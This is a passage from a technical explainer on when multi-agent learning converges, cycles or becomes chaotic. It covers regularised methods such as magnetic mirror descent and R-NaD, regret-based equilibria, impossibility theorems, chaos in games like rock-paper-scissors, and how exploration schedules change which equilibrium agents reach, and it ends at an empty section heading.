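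*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) defines average-iterate convergence as the average of all policies so far approaching an equilibrium. In last-iterate convergence, the policies themselves approach an equilibrium. Common learning rules often lack last-iterate convergence. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) notes that in zero-sum games without constraints on the players' choices, simultaneous gradient steps drive the players away from equilibrium, while alternating steps make them cycle.

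A developer could instead deploy the average policy. In a game with several moves, Rudolph and colleagues explain, averaging correctly means drawing one past policy at random before each game and playing it to the end. Averaging the parameters of neural networks is a different operation that the theorem doesn't cover, though it can still work well. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game with hidden information and found that a moving average of its parameters was consistently the stronger policy to deploy. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

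### Making the last policy settle

Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, the reference is called the magnet $\rho$, and each player updates by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q_t(a)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

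Here $q_t(a)$ is the current value of action $a$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty with weight $\alpha$ pulls the policy towards the magnet, and the last term keeps each step small. Without the penalty ($\alpha = 0$), nothing damps the cycles. Sokota and colleagues proved that in one-shot games, if $\alpha > 0$ and the step size $\eta$ is at most $\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value, each step multiplies the distance to a single regularised equilibrium by at most $1/(1 + \eta\alpha)$.

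The regularised equilibrium only approximates a Nash equilibrium. With a uniform magnet it is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes choose worse ones. A developer can get a more accurate last policy by lowering $\alpha$, but the guaranteed convergence is then slower. For example, suppose matching pennies is changed so that the matcher wins 3 when both players show heads. At the Nash equilibrium, both players then show heads a third of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the matcher settles at 47% heads, with an exploitability of about 0.27. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it settles at 35% and the exploitability falls to about 0.025. But at the largest step size the theorem allows, the number of steps that guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the initial distance to the regularised equilibrium rises from 66 to about 6,200.

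Regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, avoids the permanent bias by moving the reference. It repeats three steps:

1. Add a penalty to the rewards for straying from the reference policy, in a way that keeps the game zero-sum.
2. Train until the players settle in this modified game.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference.

The solutions of these modified games converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet and $\alpha$ is guaranteed to converge only to the regularised equilibrium, as Holeček and Lisý point out.

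*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which DeepMind trained with R-NaD. DeepNash learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, at the level of human experts. In DeepMind's announcement, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) wrote that its style of play converges to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem supports the design, but it assumes that the players solve each modified game, and DeepNash only approximates those solutions with a neural network trained on sampled games. Stratego's game tree has about $10^{535}$ nodes, far too many to calculate how exploitable the final policy is.

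Using a learned simulator adds the assumption that the simulator is accurate. Holeček and Lisý's system trains policies partly on games generated by a learned model of the rules, so R-NaD's convergence guarantee applies only if that model is ideal. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, a model that received both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly. When it received only one player's actions, its error grew during training.

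The relation between step size and regularisation has helped well beyond the small games where the theorem applies. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a Stratego agent called Ataraxos with strong regularisation and large updates early on, then reduced both together. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Only Niemeijer could adapt over the 20 games, so he would probably have found an obvious weakness, but a match against one person doesn't bound exploitability.

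### Methods with better theorems did not win in practice

Rudolph and colleagues tested ordinary policy-gradient methods, which push the policy directly towards higher reward, on five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Many researchers had assumed that these methods would fail in such games because they cycle. The five games have millions of decision situations but are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

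The study compared seven algorithms over about 7,000 training runs. Three were ordinary policy-gradient methods: PPO, the related PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. Three others adapted older algorithms with convergence proofs to deep learning. NFSP responds to the opponent's average play, PSRO builds up a population of policies, and ESCHER minimises regret at every decision. The seventh was R-NaD. The study tried 50 settings for each algorithm and game, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each.

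The three policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. R-NaD and NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, PSRO was largely uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive everywhere. R-NaD's stronger convergence theorem therefore gave it no advantage over magnetic mirror descent here.

All three winning methods reward randomness in the policy and limit the size of each update, so the result doesn't show that regularisation is unnecessary. Rudolph and colleagues even set the reward for randomness higher than is usual in single-agent training. They also warn against reading too much into the comparison. Four of the five games are similar, each older family had only one representative, and runs stopped after 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling. A convergence theorem describes where a method would eventually end up, but a developer with a fixed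 budget also needs to know how far the method gets within that budget.

### Common rewards and potential games

In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ of the joint action changes by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone switches action:

$$u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = \Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i})$$

In a common-reward game, $\Phi$ is the shared reward. Congestion games, in which drivers or computer programs compete for limited capacity, are potential games too.

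If agents take turns and switch only when they gain, $\Phi$ rises at every switch. There are finitely many joint actions, so the switching must stop, and it can only stop at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains from another switch. This guarantee applies to the last policy, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach or whether it is a good one. Two robots in a corridor will settle on passing left or on passing right, and a forecaster can't predict which from the potential function alone.

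The guarantee also depends on the robots taking turns. If they begin on different sides and both switch at once, they are on different sides again, and can repeat this forever. Smaller steps usually prevent this, but the safe step size may depend on the number of agents. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, calculate this limit for a large population choosing between two identical roads. Suppose travel time equals the number of drivers on the road and everyone uses Hedge with a step size of 0.01. With up to about 400 drivers, traffic settles into an even split. With 1,000 drivers, about 99% take one road one day and the other road the next. Averaged over days, each road carries half of the traffic, as at equilibrium, but the average journey takes almost twice as long.

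This is consistent with the regret bound, which assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. Travel times here go up to 1,000. Rescaling them to fit the bound turns the step size of 0.01 into 10, and the term $\eta/8$ alone then allows a regret of 1.25, more than the largest possible regret. A developer who adds agents without adjusting the step size can lose a guarantee that held in smaller tests.

### Games with mixed interests

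In a general game, low regret no longer leads to a Nash equilibrium. It leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions such that no player would gain by committing to one fixed action beforehand:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i'$$

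If $\sigma$ is the record of play, drawing from it means picking a past round at random. The most that player $i$ could gain by switching to a fixed action then equals that player's average regret. If everyone's average regret is low, the record is by definition close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. But the players' actions may be correlated in the record, so their separate average policies may not form an equilibrium.

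In some games, knowing that no agent has regret is enough to bound the group's total cost. Consider a congestion game where each resource costs $ax + b$ when $x$ agents use it, with $a$ and $b$ not negative. Let $C^*$ be the lowest possible total cost and $\bar C$ the agents' average total cost. If no agent has regret, each agent's average cost is no higher than if it had always followed its part of the plan that achieves $C^*$. A known inequality for these games limits the sum of these alternative costs to $\tfrac53 C^* + \tfrac13 \bar C$. So $\bar C \le \tfrac53 C^* + \tfrac13 \bar C$, which rearranges to $\bar C \le 2.5\,C^*$.

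Piliouras and colleagues show that this bound fails if $b$ can be negative. Suppose the first task on a machine takes one second and each later task takes two, because the machine has to cool down first. The cost of $x$ tasks is then $2x - 1$, which is positive whenever the machine has a task, even though $b = -1$. No finite bound holds for every game in a class that allows such costs.

They argued more broadly in July 2026 that low regret doesn't guarantee sensible or stable behaviour. They proved that in some congestion games, agents' regret can vanish rapidly even though every agent plays a strictly dominated action in every round. An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better whatever the other agents do.

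For example, suppose two robots repeatedly meet in a corridor. Each robot earns 1 if both pass on the same side and 0 otherwise, and loses 0.1 if it stops first. Both robots stop every round, then pass on the left in odd rounds and on the right in even rounds, so each earns 0.9 per round. Always passing on one side without stopping would have matched the partner only half the time and earned an average of 0.5, so each robot's average regret is −0.4. Stopping is still pointless, because a robot that followed the same pattern without stopping would earn 1 per round.

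The theorem relies on specially chosen algorithms that developers might never use, such as one that follows a script and switches to Hedge if its regret grows. Hedge itself would soon make stopping very unlikely. With a step size of 0.04, the probability of stopping and passing left falls by 0.4% per round relative to that of passing left without stopping, and after 5,500 rounds the ratio is below one in a billion. A developer who knows the exact learning rule can therefore predict more than one who knows only that it has low regret.

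Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Agents whose swap regret vanishes can't keep playing dominated actions, but their policies can still be chaotic. Piliouras and colleagues construct games with six agents and two actions each, in which swap regret vanishes quickly and the average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium while the actual policies move chaotically. The agents use the replicator dynamic, the limit of Hedge as its step size shrinks to zero.

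The proof requires two groups of three agents to start as exact mirror images, which a random start would almost never produce. When Piliouras and colleagues added tiny differences in simulation, the agents left the chaotic region and ended up in cycles rather than at an equilibrium. Which cycle they ended up in depended on the exact differences.

### What the impossibility results rule out

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's updates depend on its own payoffs but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent learners are usually uncoupled. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule in a broad class of smooth, deterministic dynamics leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Their result does not rule out convergence in particular classes of games, or in training where a central program uses everyone's rewards. Randomness can also help. Hart and Mas-Colell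 later found a random uncoupled rule that converges to approximate equilibria, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) note in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*.

Another obstacle is computing time. Finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium in a general game is PPAD-complete, as Albrecht and colleagues note in their textbook. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. If agents could quickly reach an approximate equilibrium in every game, simulating them would be such a method. Piliouras and colleagues quote a version of this argument from the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." But this result concerns the worst case. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games efficiently, and a particular general game may be easy too.

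Milionis and colleagues prove an impossibility result that holds even when players know each other's payoffs. It covers every rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, meaning that the next policies depend only on the current ones. For some games, no such rule leads play to the Nash equilibria from every starting point and also keeps play at each equilibrium once it is there.

The example is a two-player game with three actions each, in which the Nash equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of possible policies has no hole in it. If the learning rule brought play to the loop from every starting point and kept it at every equilibrium once there, it would continuously shrink a solid shape onto a ring, which is impossible without tearing the shape. Therefore, either some starting points must lead elsewhere, or the rule must move play away from some of the equilibria.

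This theorem is less discouraging for a developer than it sounds. It doesn't show how many starting points fail. A developer might also be happy with a rule that always led to one chosen equilibrium, even though it wouldn't count as a success under the theorem because it would leave the other equilibria. Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that does converge in typical games, whose equilibria are isolated, but it requires an equilibrium to be known in advance, so it doesn't make finding one any easier.

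The impossibility result also extends to approximate equilibria, for a set of games that isn't negligibly small. In this case, the requirement is that play can stay at or keep returning to every approximate equilibrium, and to nothing else. None of these theorems covers most deep reinforcement learning, because it samples at random and often uses stored experience. They don't show that a given training run will fail, but they do mean that anyone who predicts a Nash equilibrium in a general game needs a reason specific to that game or learning rule.

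### Sink equilibria as an alternative forecast

If agents may never reach a Nash equilibrium, a forecaster can instead predict the set of joint actions in which they will get stuck. The forecaster draws a graph with one node for each joint action, and an arrow from one node to another wherever a single player can make that switch without lowering its own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of nodes that are all reachable from one another, with no arrow leading out. Every finite game has at least one. In matching pennies, the four joint actions form a cycle, so together they form the only sink. The corridor game without stopping has two sinks, "both left" and "both right".

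*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) uses this graph to calculate how likely play is to end in each sink. Its model follows a noisy version of the replicator dynamic. At each node, a player's chance of switching strategies is proportional to the gain from switching.

Suppose each robot now gets a reward of 2 when both pass on the right, and still gets 1 when both pass on the left. If the robots are on different sides, one would gain 2 by moving to the right and the other would gain 1 by moving to the left, so they end up on the right with probability 2/3. If all four joint actions are equally likely at the start, the forecast probability of the right-hand convention is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac{7}{12}$, or about 58%. A developer can score this forecast over many seeds, unlike a statement that both conventions are equilibria.

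The forecast's accuracy depends on the assumed dynamic, which deep reinforcement learning may not follow. The size of the payoff table is a bigger obstacle. Hakim and colleagues show that finding the sinks takes little more time than reading the full table, but the table can be enormous. In the foraging task, the two agents can be in more than 10,000 combinations of positions. With six actions available in each, an agent has more than $6^{10{,}000}$ deterministic policies, and each pair of policies would need its own node. In practice, a developer would have to draw the graph for a small set of candidate policies, which would leave out anything else the agents might learn.

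## Simulating the learning process on a small game

If no theorem covers a game and its learning rule, a developer can simulate the learning rule on a small version of the game. Each simulation usually takes seconds, so the developer can try hundreds of starting points and settings and see whether the policies settle, cycle, or keep changing without repeating.

### Reducing a training set-up to a payoff table

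The developer first picks a few candidate policies for each agent, such as checkpoints from earlier runs or simple hand-written rules. For two foragers, these might be "wait at the shared item", "take the single item first" and "follow the other forager". The developer then freezes the candidates, plays every combination many times and records each agent's average return. Three candidates per agent make nine combinations, so playing each one 1,000 times takes 9,000 episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, each average has a standard error of about 0.016, and a forecast shouldn't rely on payoff differences that small.

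This gives an ordinary payoff table in which each action is a whole policy. Czechowski and Piliouras (2022) note in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* that tables made by averaging simulated games can lack the special structure, such as zero-sum payoffs, that many convergence theorems require.

Each agent's state is now a short list of probabilities, one per candidate. The learning rule calculates the agents' next probabilities from their current ones, so the whole process is a dynamical system.

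### The replicator equation for matching pennies

Let $p$ be the matcher's probability of heads and $q$ the opponent's. To the matcher, heads is worth $2(2q-1)$ more than tails. Each round, Hedge multiplies the matcher's odds of heads by an exponential of this difference, and does the same for the opponent with the opposite sign:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\,e^{2\eta(2q_t-1)}, \qquad \frac{q_{t+1}}{1-q_{t+1}} = \frac{q_t}{1-q_t}\,e^{-2\eta(2p_t-1)}$$

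Taking logarithms, dividing by the step size $\eta$ and letting $\eta$ shrink to zero gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -2q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

This is the replicator dynamic for matching pennies. In a general game, the probability $x_i$ of action $i$ changes at the rate $x_i(u_i - \bar u)$, where $u_i$ is the action's current payoff and $\bar u$ is the player's average payoff. Biologists use the same equation for competing species.

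To see where play goes, consider the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$. The rate of change of its logarithm is

$$\frac{1-2p}{p(1-p)}\frac{dp}{dt} + \frac{1-2q}{q(1-q)}\frac{dq}{dt} = 2(1-2p)(2q-1) - 2(1-2q)(2p-1) = 0$$

so the product stays constant. It reaches its maximum of 0.0625 only when both players are at 50:50, and it falls to zero when either player always shows the same side. Any other starting point therefore leads to a closed loop around the equilibrium. From $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the product stays at 0.06 and $p$ swings between 0.6 and 0.4 forever.

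### Real steps spiral outwards

Computer programs take steps of a definite size, which changes the forecast. Starting again from $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, suppose both players take one Hedge step with $\eta = 0.5$. The matcher stays at 0.6, because heads and tails are worth the same against a 50:50 opponent. For the opponent, heads is worth −0.2 and tails +0.2, so

$$q_{\text{new}} = \frac{e^{-0.1}}{e^{-0.1} + e^{0.1}} \approx 0.45$$

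The product falls from 0.0600 to about 0.0594, so play has moved to a slightly wider loop. The same happens at every step. When the two players' log-odds are plotted against each other, the loops are convex curves and each Hedge step moves in a straight line along the tangent, so it always ends outside the loop. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) notes that Bailey and Piliouras described such divergence in zero-sum games in 2018.

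Near the equilibrium, a step size of 0.5 increases the distance from it by about 12% per round. With a step size of 0.01, the increase is 0.005% per round, or about 3% over a full lap of about 630 rounds. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. A developer should therefore run the simulation with the step size that the real code uses, because the smooth equation can give a different answer.

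### Fixed points, limit cycles and bifurcations

Forgetting can reverse the spiral. In experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule from experimental economics, each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every action. A simple version of the rule is

$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + u_i, \qquad x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the old score that the player forgets each round, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the player favours high scores. With $\alpha = 0$, this is Hedge with step size $\beta$. If the scores settle, they settle at a quantal response equilibrium, with $x_i$ proportional to $e^{u_i/T}$ and $T = \alpha/\beta$. Researchers call $T$ the exploration rate, because a higher $T$ makes the players choose more evenly among their actions.

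In matching pennies, one round near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2 + \beta^2}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, this factor is below 1 if $\alpha$ is above about 0.134. If players forget 20% per round, their policies return to 50:50, which is a fixed point, a state that the learning rule leaves unchanged. If they forget 10%, play moves away from 50:50 until each player's probability of heads swings between roughly 20% and 80%, with a lap about every 14 rounds. Play that starts further out comes inwards to the same loop. Such a loop, which nearby paths approach, is a limit cycle. (The loops of the replicator dynamic aren't limit cycles, since each starting point stays on its own loop.)

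A bifurcation is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour when a setting crosses a threshold, as happens here at $\alpha = 0.134$. A developer who tested forgetting rates of 15% and 20% would see stable play at both and could wrongly expect it at 10%.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially while the state stays within bounds. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate of growth. If two runs start a tiny distance $d_0$ apart and are $d_t$ apart at time $t$, the largest exponent is

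$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty}\ \lim_{d_0 \to 0}\ \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

A positive $\lambda$ in a bounded system is the usual sign of chaos. On the loops of matching pennies, $\lambda$ is zero. Two runs on neighbouring loops drift apart because one lap takes slightly longer than the other, but the gap grows at a steady rate, not exponentially.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos with one more action per player. They followed the replicator dynamic in rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss pays −1. A tie pays $\varepsilon$ to one player and $-\varepsilon$ to the other, which keeps the game zero-sum. The first player started with 50% rock and $k$% paper, for $k$ from 1 to 25, and the second with 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors. They reported Lyapunov exponents for the first five starting points.

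| First player's starting share of paper | Largest exponent, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Largest exponent, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | about 0 | 0.012 |
| 5% | about 0 | about 0 |

When the payoff for a tie was zero, all the Lyapunov exponents were zero to within numerical error. When it was nonzero, chaotic and regular starting points were so close together that Sato and colleagues considered it impossible to predict which kind an arbitrary starting point would be.

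An exponent of 0.062 severely limits how far ahead a developer can forecast. If the developer knows the starting policies to within one part in a million and can tolerate an error of 0.1, the forecast is usable for about 190 units of time. One lap close to the equilibrium takes about 10 units. Measuring the starting policies a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 110 units.

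But some targets remain predictable even when play is chaotic. On all these paths, chaotic or not, each player's long-run average payoff equals its payoff at the Nash equilibrium, even though payoffs at any given moment vary more. The general pattern of play may also be predictable. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) fitted approximate learning equations to the $\varepsilon = 0.25$ game. The fitted equations and the true ones gave almost indistinguishable sets of points where play crossed a chosen slice of the state space.

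Adding a player can make the dynamics chaotic, as adding a tie payoff can. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors isn't chaotic for two players under the replicator dynamic, but Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte found chaos when three players sit in a ring and each plays against both neighbours (*Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, 2020).

### How common is chaos in random games?

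Games picked by researchers may be unusual, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random to find out what is typical. Each player had 50 moves, so the state consisted of 98 independent probabilities. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution and varied the correlation $\Gamma$ between the two players' payoffs from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated). The players learned by experience-weighted attraction.

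Learning mostly reached a fixed point when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. It mostly ended in limit cycles or chaos when the players' payoffs were unrelated to each other and they remembered for a long time. In the chaotic runs, payoffs went through calm periods and bursts of large swings, as prices do in financial markets.

Some of this behaviour depends on the mathematics being exact. Galla and Farmer report that a move's probability could fall as low as $10^{-72}$ before it became popular again. Their players update the score of every move, including those they never make. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns only from the actions it takes, so it would never try a move that unlikely again and couldn't rediscover it. Galla and Farmer also tested players who learn from sampled moves, however, and *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*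 (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) reports that the differences were not dramatic.

Sanders and colleagues extended the analysis to more players. They also included games in which payoffs are positively correlated, and found this overall pattern:

| Payoffs | Long memory (low $\alpha/\beta$) | Short memory (high $\alpha/\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| Players tend to have opposed interests | Chaos, with some limit cycles | One fixed point |
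| Players tend to have shared interests | Several fixed points, and the start decides which | One fixed point |

The left-hand column takes up more of the range as players are added. For unrelated payoffs and very many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculated that learning has a stable fixed point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where $p$ is the number of players, $e$ is about 2.718 and $\beta$ is rescaled to allow for the number of actions. The threshold is 1.65 for two players and 4.95 for ten. In two-player zero-sum games, chaos appears only as forgetting vanishes, but with three or more players it occurs over a whole range of forgetting rates.

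These results are less certain for many players than for two. A payoff table for ten players with ten actions each needs a hundred billion random numbers, so Sanders and colleagues stopped their simulations at five players with four actions each, where the simulations matched the formula only roughly. They also counted a run as chaotic if it hadn't settled or started to repeat after 500,000 steps, although some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle. They say they also calculated Lyapunov exponents and most of these runs really were chaotic, but they don't present those results.

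More importantly, random games may not resemble the ones that developers build. If all agents share one reward, for example, the game is a potential game, which random draws almost never produce. The random-game studies are therefore most useful as a starting estimate for games with no known structure.

### Best-reply cycles as a quick test

For a particular payoff table, a simpler test may already give a useful warning. Two players take turns making their best reply to the other's last move. They either stop at a Nash equilibrium, where each player's move is a best reply to the other's, or repeat a cycle of moves, as in matching pennies.

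Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, turned this into a forecast of how often learning fails to converge:

$$F = \frac{C}{C + n_1}$$

Here $C$ is the number of moves per player that belong to cycles, and $n_1$ is the number of best-reply fixed points. A game with one cycle of two moves per player and one fixed point has $F = 2/3$. Matching pennies has $F = 1$, and the corridor game with two passing sides has $F = 0$.

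They tested the formula on 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, running each of six learning algorithms from 100 starting points per game. The algorithms included reinforcement learning, the replicator dynamic and learning by players who try to anticipate their opponents. Across groups of games with the same cycles and fixed points, $F$ explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each algorithm failed to converge.

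$F$ works better for comparing games than as an exact probability. It underestimated how often learning converges under reinforcement learning and under fictitious play, in which players respond to the opponent's average past behaviour. Fictitious play often reached equilibria in which players randomise, which alternating best replies can never reach. Learning also failed to converge in some games without any cycle. $F$ also leaves out the step size and the forgetting rate, which determine whether learning converges in matching pennies.

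Best-reply cycles are common in large competitive games. With ten moves per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of random games have at least one. Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether games that people design are different. They compare this to a question in ecology, where Robert May calculated that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, even though many real ones have lasted a long time.

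### Arbitrary complexity and adaptive step sizes

Even a better theory may not be able to predict the learning path in every game, so simulation may still be necessary. Andrade and colleagues proved that, with a suitable payoff table, the replicator dynamic can imitate essentially any smooth dynamical system to any desired precision. As an example, they built a game whose learning path follows the Lorenz system, a chaotic model from weather research. The players in this game have no regret in the long run. However, the theorem concerns specially built tables and doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs in practice.

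Another possible remedy is to let the step size adapt during training. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) studies this for a large population of drivers who use Hedge to choose between two roads. The drivers take larger steps when the two roads have been about equally good on average, and smaller steps when one has been clearly better. Similar methods had stabilised learning in small games, but the paper proves that chaos can persist in this game.

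They use the Li–Yorke definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that any two paths from the set keep coming arbitrarily close together and moving apart again. Li and Yorke proved that, for one variable and a fixed step size, a single cycle of length three guarantees such a set.

An example shows how much this definition leaves open. Suppose 1,000 drivers use Hedge with a fixed step size of 0.01. Travel time is 0.6 minutes per driver on the first road and 1.4 minutes per driver on the second. At equilibrium, 700 drivers take the first road and everyone travels for 420 minutes. The share $x$ on the first road changes from day to day by

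$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{20(x - 0.7)}}$$

This rule has a three-day cycle in which about 99.99%, then 97%, then 13% of drivers take the first road. By the theorem, the system is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. But the cycle is stable, and small deviations from it shrink by almost half every three days. Traffic that starts with an even split soon follows the cycle closely, so a forecaster can predict it well. Chaotic starting points exist, but a random start may have no chance of landing on one. A proof of Li–Yorke chaos is thus a reason to run simulations, but it doesn't by itself mean typical runs will be unpredictable.

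This predictable cycle, like the traffic that swings between two identical roads, is worse than equilibrium, with the average journey taking 78% longer. In the zero-sum chaos that Sato and colleagues found, players do no worse on average than at equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts this with its own model, in which agents have closely aligned interests but learn with fixed step sizes. When that model is chaotic, agents persistently fail to coordinate and do worse than at equilibrium, even on average over time.

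### Conditions that rule out chaos

Sometimes a developer can rule out chaos without a simulation. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a smooth system with two variables, moving in continuous time within a bounded region, can settle or cycle but can't be chaotic. Roughly speaking, its path can't cross itself, and in a plane this forces the path to settle or approach a loop. The theorem can apply to games with two players and two actions each, because they have just two variables, $p$ and $q$.

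Czechowski and Piliouras extended this conclusion to games with any number of players, as long as each player has two actions, each player's payoff depends on at most one other player, and the game doesn't split into unconnected games. The payoffs can otherwise take any values. A supply chain could satisfy these conditions if each firm chose between two order sizes and reacted only to its own supplier. The result covers the replicator dynamic and a wider family of related learning rules.

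These theorems apply to continuous time, so they cover real training only if the steps are small enough. The traffic example has only one variable but is still Li–Yorke chaotic, because drivers overreact from one day to the next. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) also found chaos in discrete-time learning with two players and two actions, when the players switch moves quickly.

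Exploration offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the type of game. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, studied a continuous-time version of Q-learning that is equivalent to the replicator dynamic with forgetting. They proved that the last policies converge to a single quantal response equilibrium from any start if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

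$$T > \delta\,(N-1)$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\delta$ is the most that one other agent can change the reward of any action by switching its own. Exploration adds a pull towards even choice, and above this threshold the pull is stronger than anything the agents' reactions to one another can produce.

Guaranteeing a unique outcome can reduce the reward. In the corridor game with a reward of 1 for passing on the same side, $\delta = 1$, so the theorem requires $T > 1$. Solving the equilibrium equation shows that $T > 0.5$ is enough, but both robots then choose their side by a coin toss and earn 0.5 on average. With $T = 0.25$, there are two stable outcomes, one for each side. In both, each robot chooses the favoured side about 98% of the time, and the robots earn about 0.96 on average. A developer who insists on a unique outcome here loses almost half of the reward. Hussain and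 colleagues also found games in which total payoff fell as exploration pushed agents to an equilibrium.

The required exploration is often much lower than the general bound. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that any positive rate is enough in continuous time for zero-sum games, including networks of them. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) shows that learning can be stable with many agents and comparatively little exploration if the network between them has a suitable structure. This qualifies the pessimistic result of Sanders and colleagues, who studied random games in which every player affects every other.

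### When a small change in exploration switches the outcome

Developers often start training with a lot of exploration and reduce it later. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) showed in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that such a schedule can permanently change which equilibrium the agents reach. They studied the same smooth form of Q-learning in potential games, where it always converges to quantal response equilibria. These equilibria move as the exploration rate changes, and at certain thresholds a stable equilibrium merges with an unstable one and both disappear, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

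Suppose the two robots earn 2 each if both pass on the right, 1 each if both pass on the left, and 0 otherwise. If both choose right with probability $p$, an equilibrium has to satisfy

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{3p - 1}{T}$$

Suppose that the robots have learned to pass on the left, and the developer slowly raises $T$. At $T = 0.32$, they still choose left about 89% of the time. The left-hand equilibrium disappears at about 0.321. At $T = 0.33$, the only remaining equilibrium has both robots choosing right 99.8% of the time, so they switch sides. If the developer then reduces $T$ to zero, they stay on the right and earn twice as much as before. The final setting, $T = 0$, is therefore not enough to predict which side they will use, because that depends on the whole schedule.

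The same mechanism can make agents worse off. Suppose two foragers can each take a small item alone for a reward of 2, or go for a shared item that gives each of them 3 if both go and nothing if only one does. They start out sharing. The equation has the same form with the roles of the actions reversed, so the threshold is again 0.321. Above that threshold, each forager finds the other too unreliable and takes the small item. They keep doing so after exploration ends, and get 2 each instead of 3.

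Leonardos and Piliouras proved that, for any factor, there is a potential game in which a period of exploration multiplies every agent's final payoff by at least that factor, and another in which it divides every agent's final payoff by at least that factor. In a small game, a developer can find the thresholds in advance by solving the equilibrium equation over a range of exploration rates. In simulated random games, *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) found that the threshold exploration rate for a unique outcome increased with the number of players and with the correlation between their payoffs.

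### What the small game leaves out

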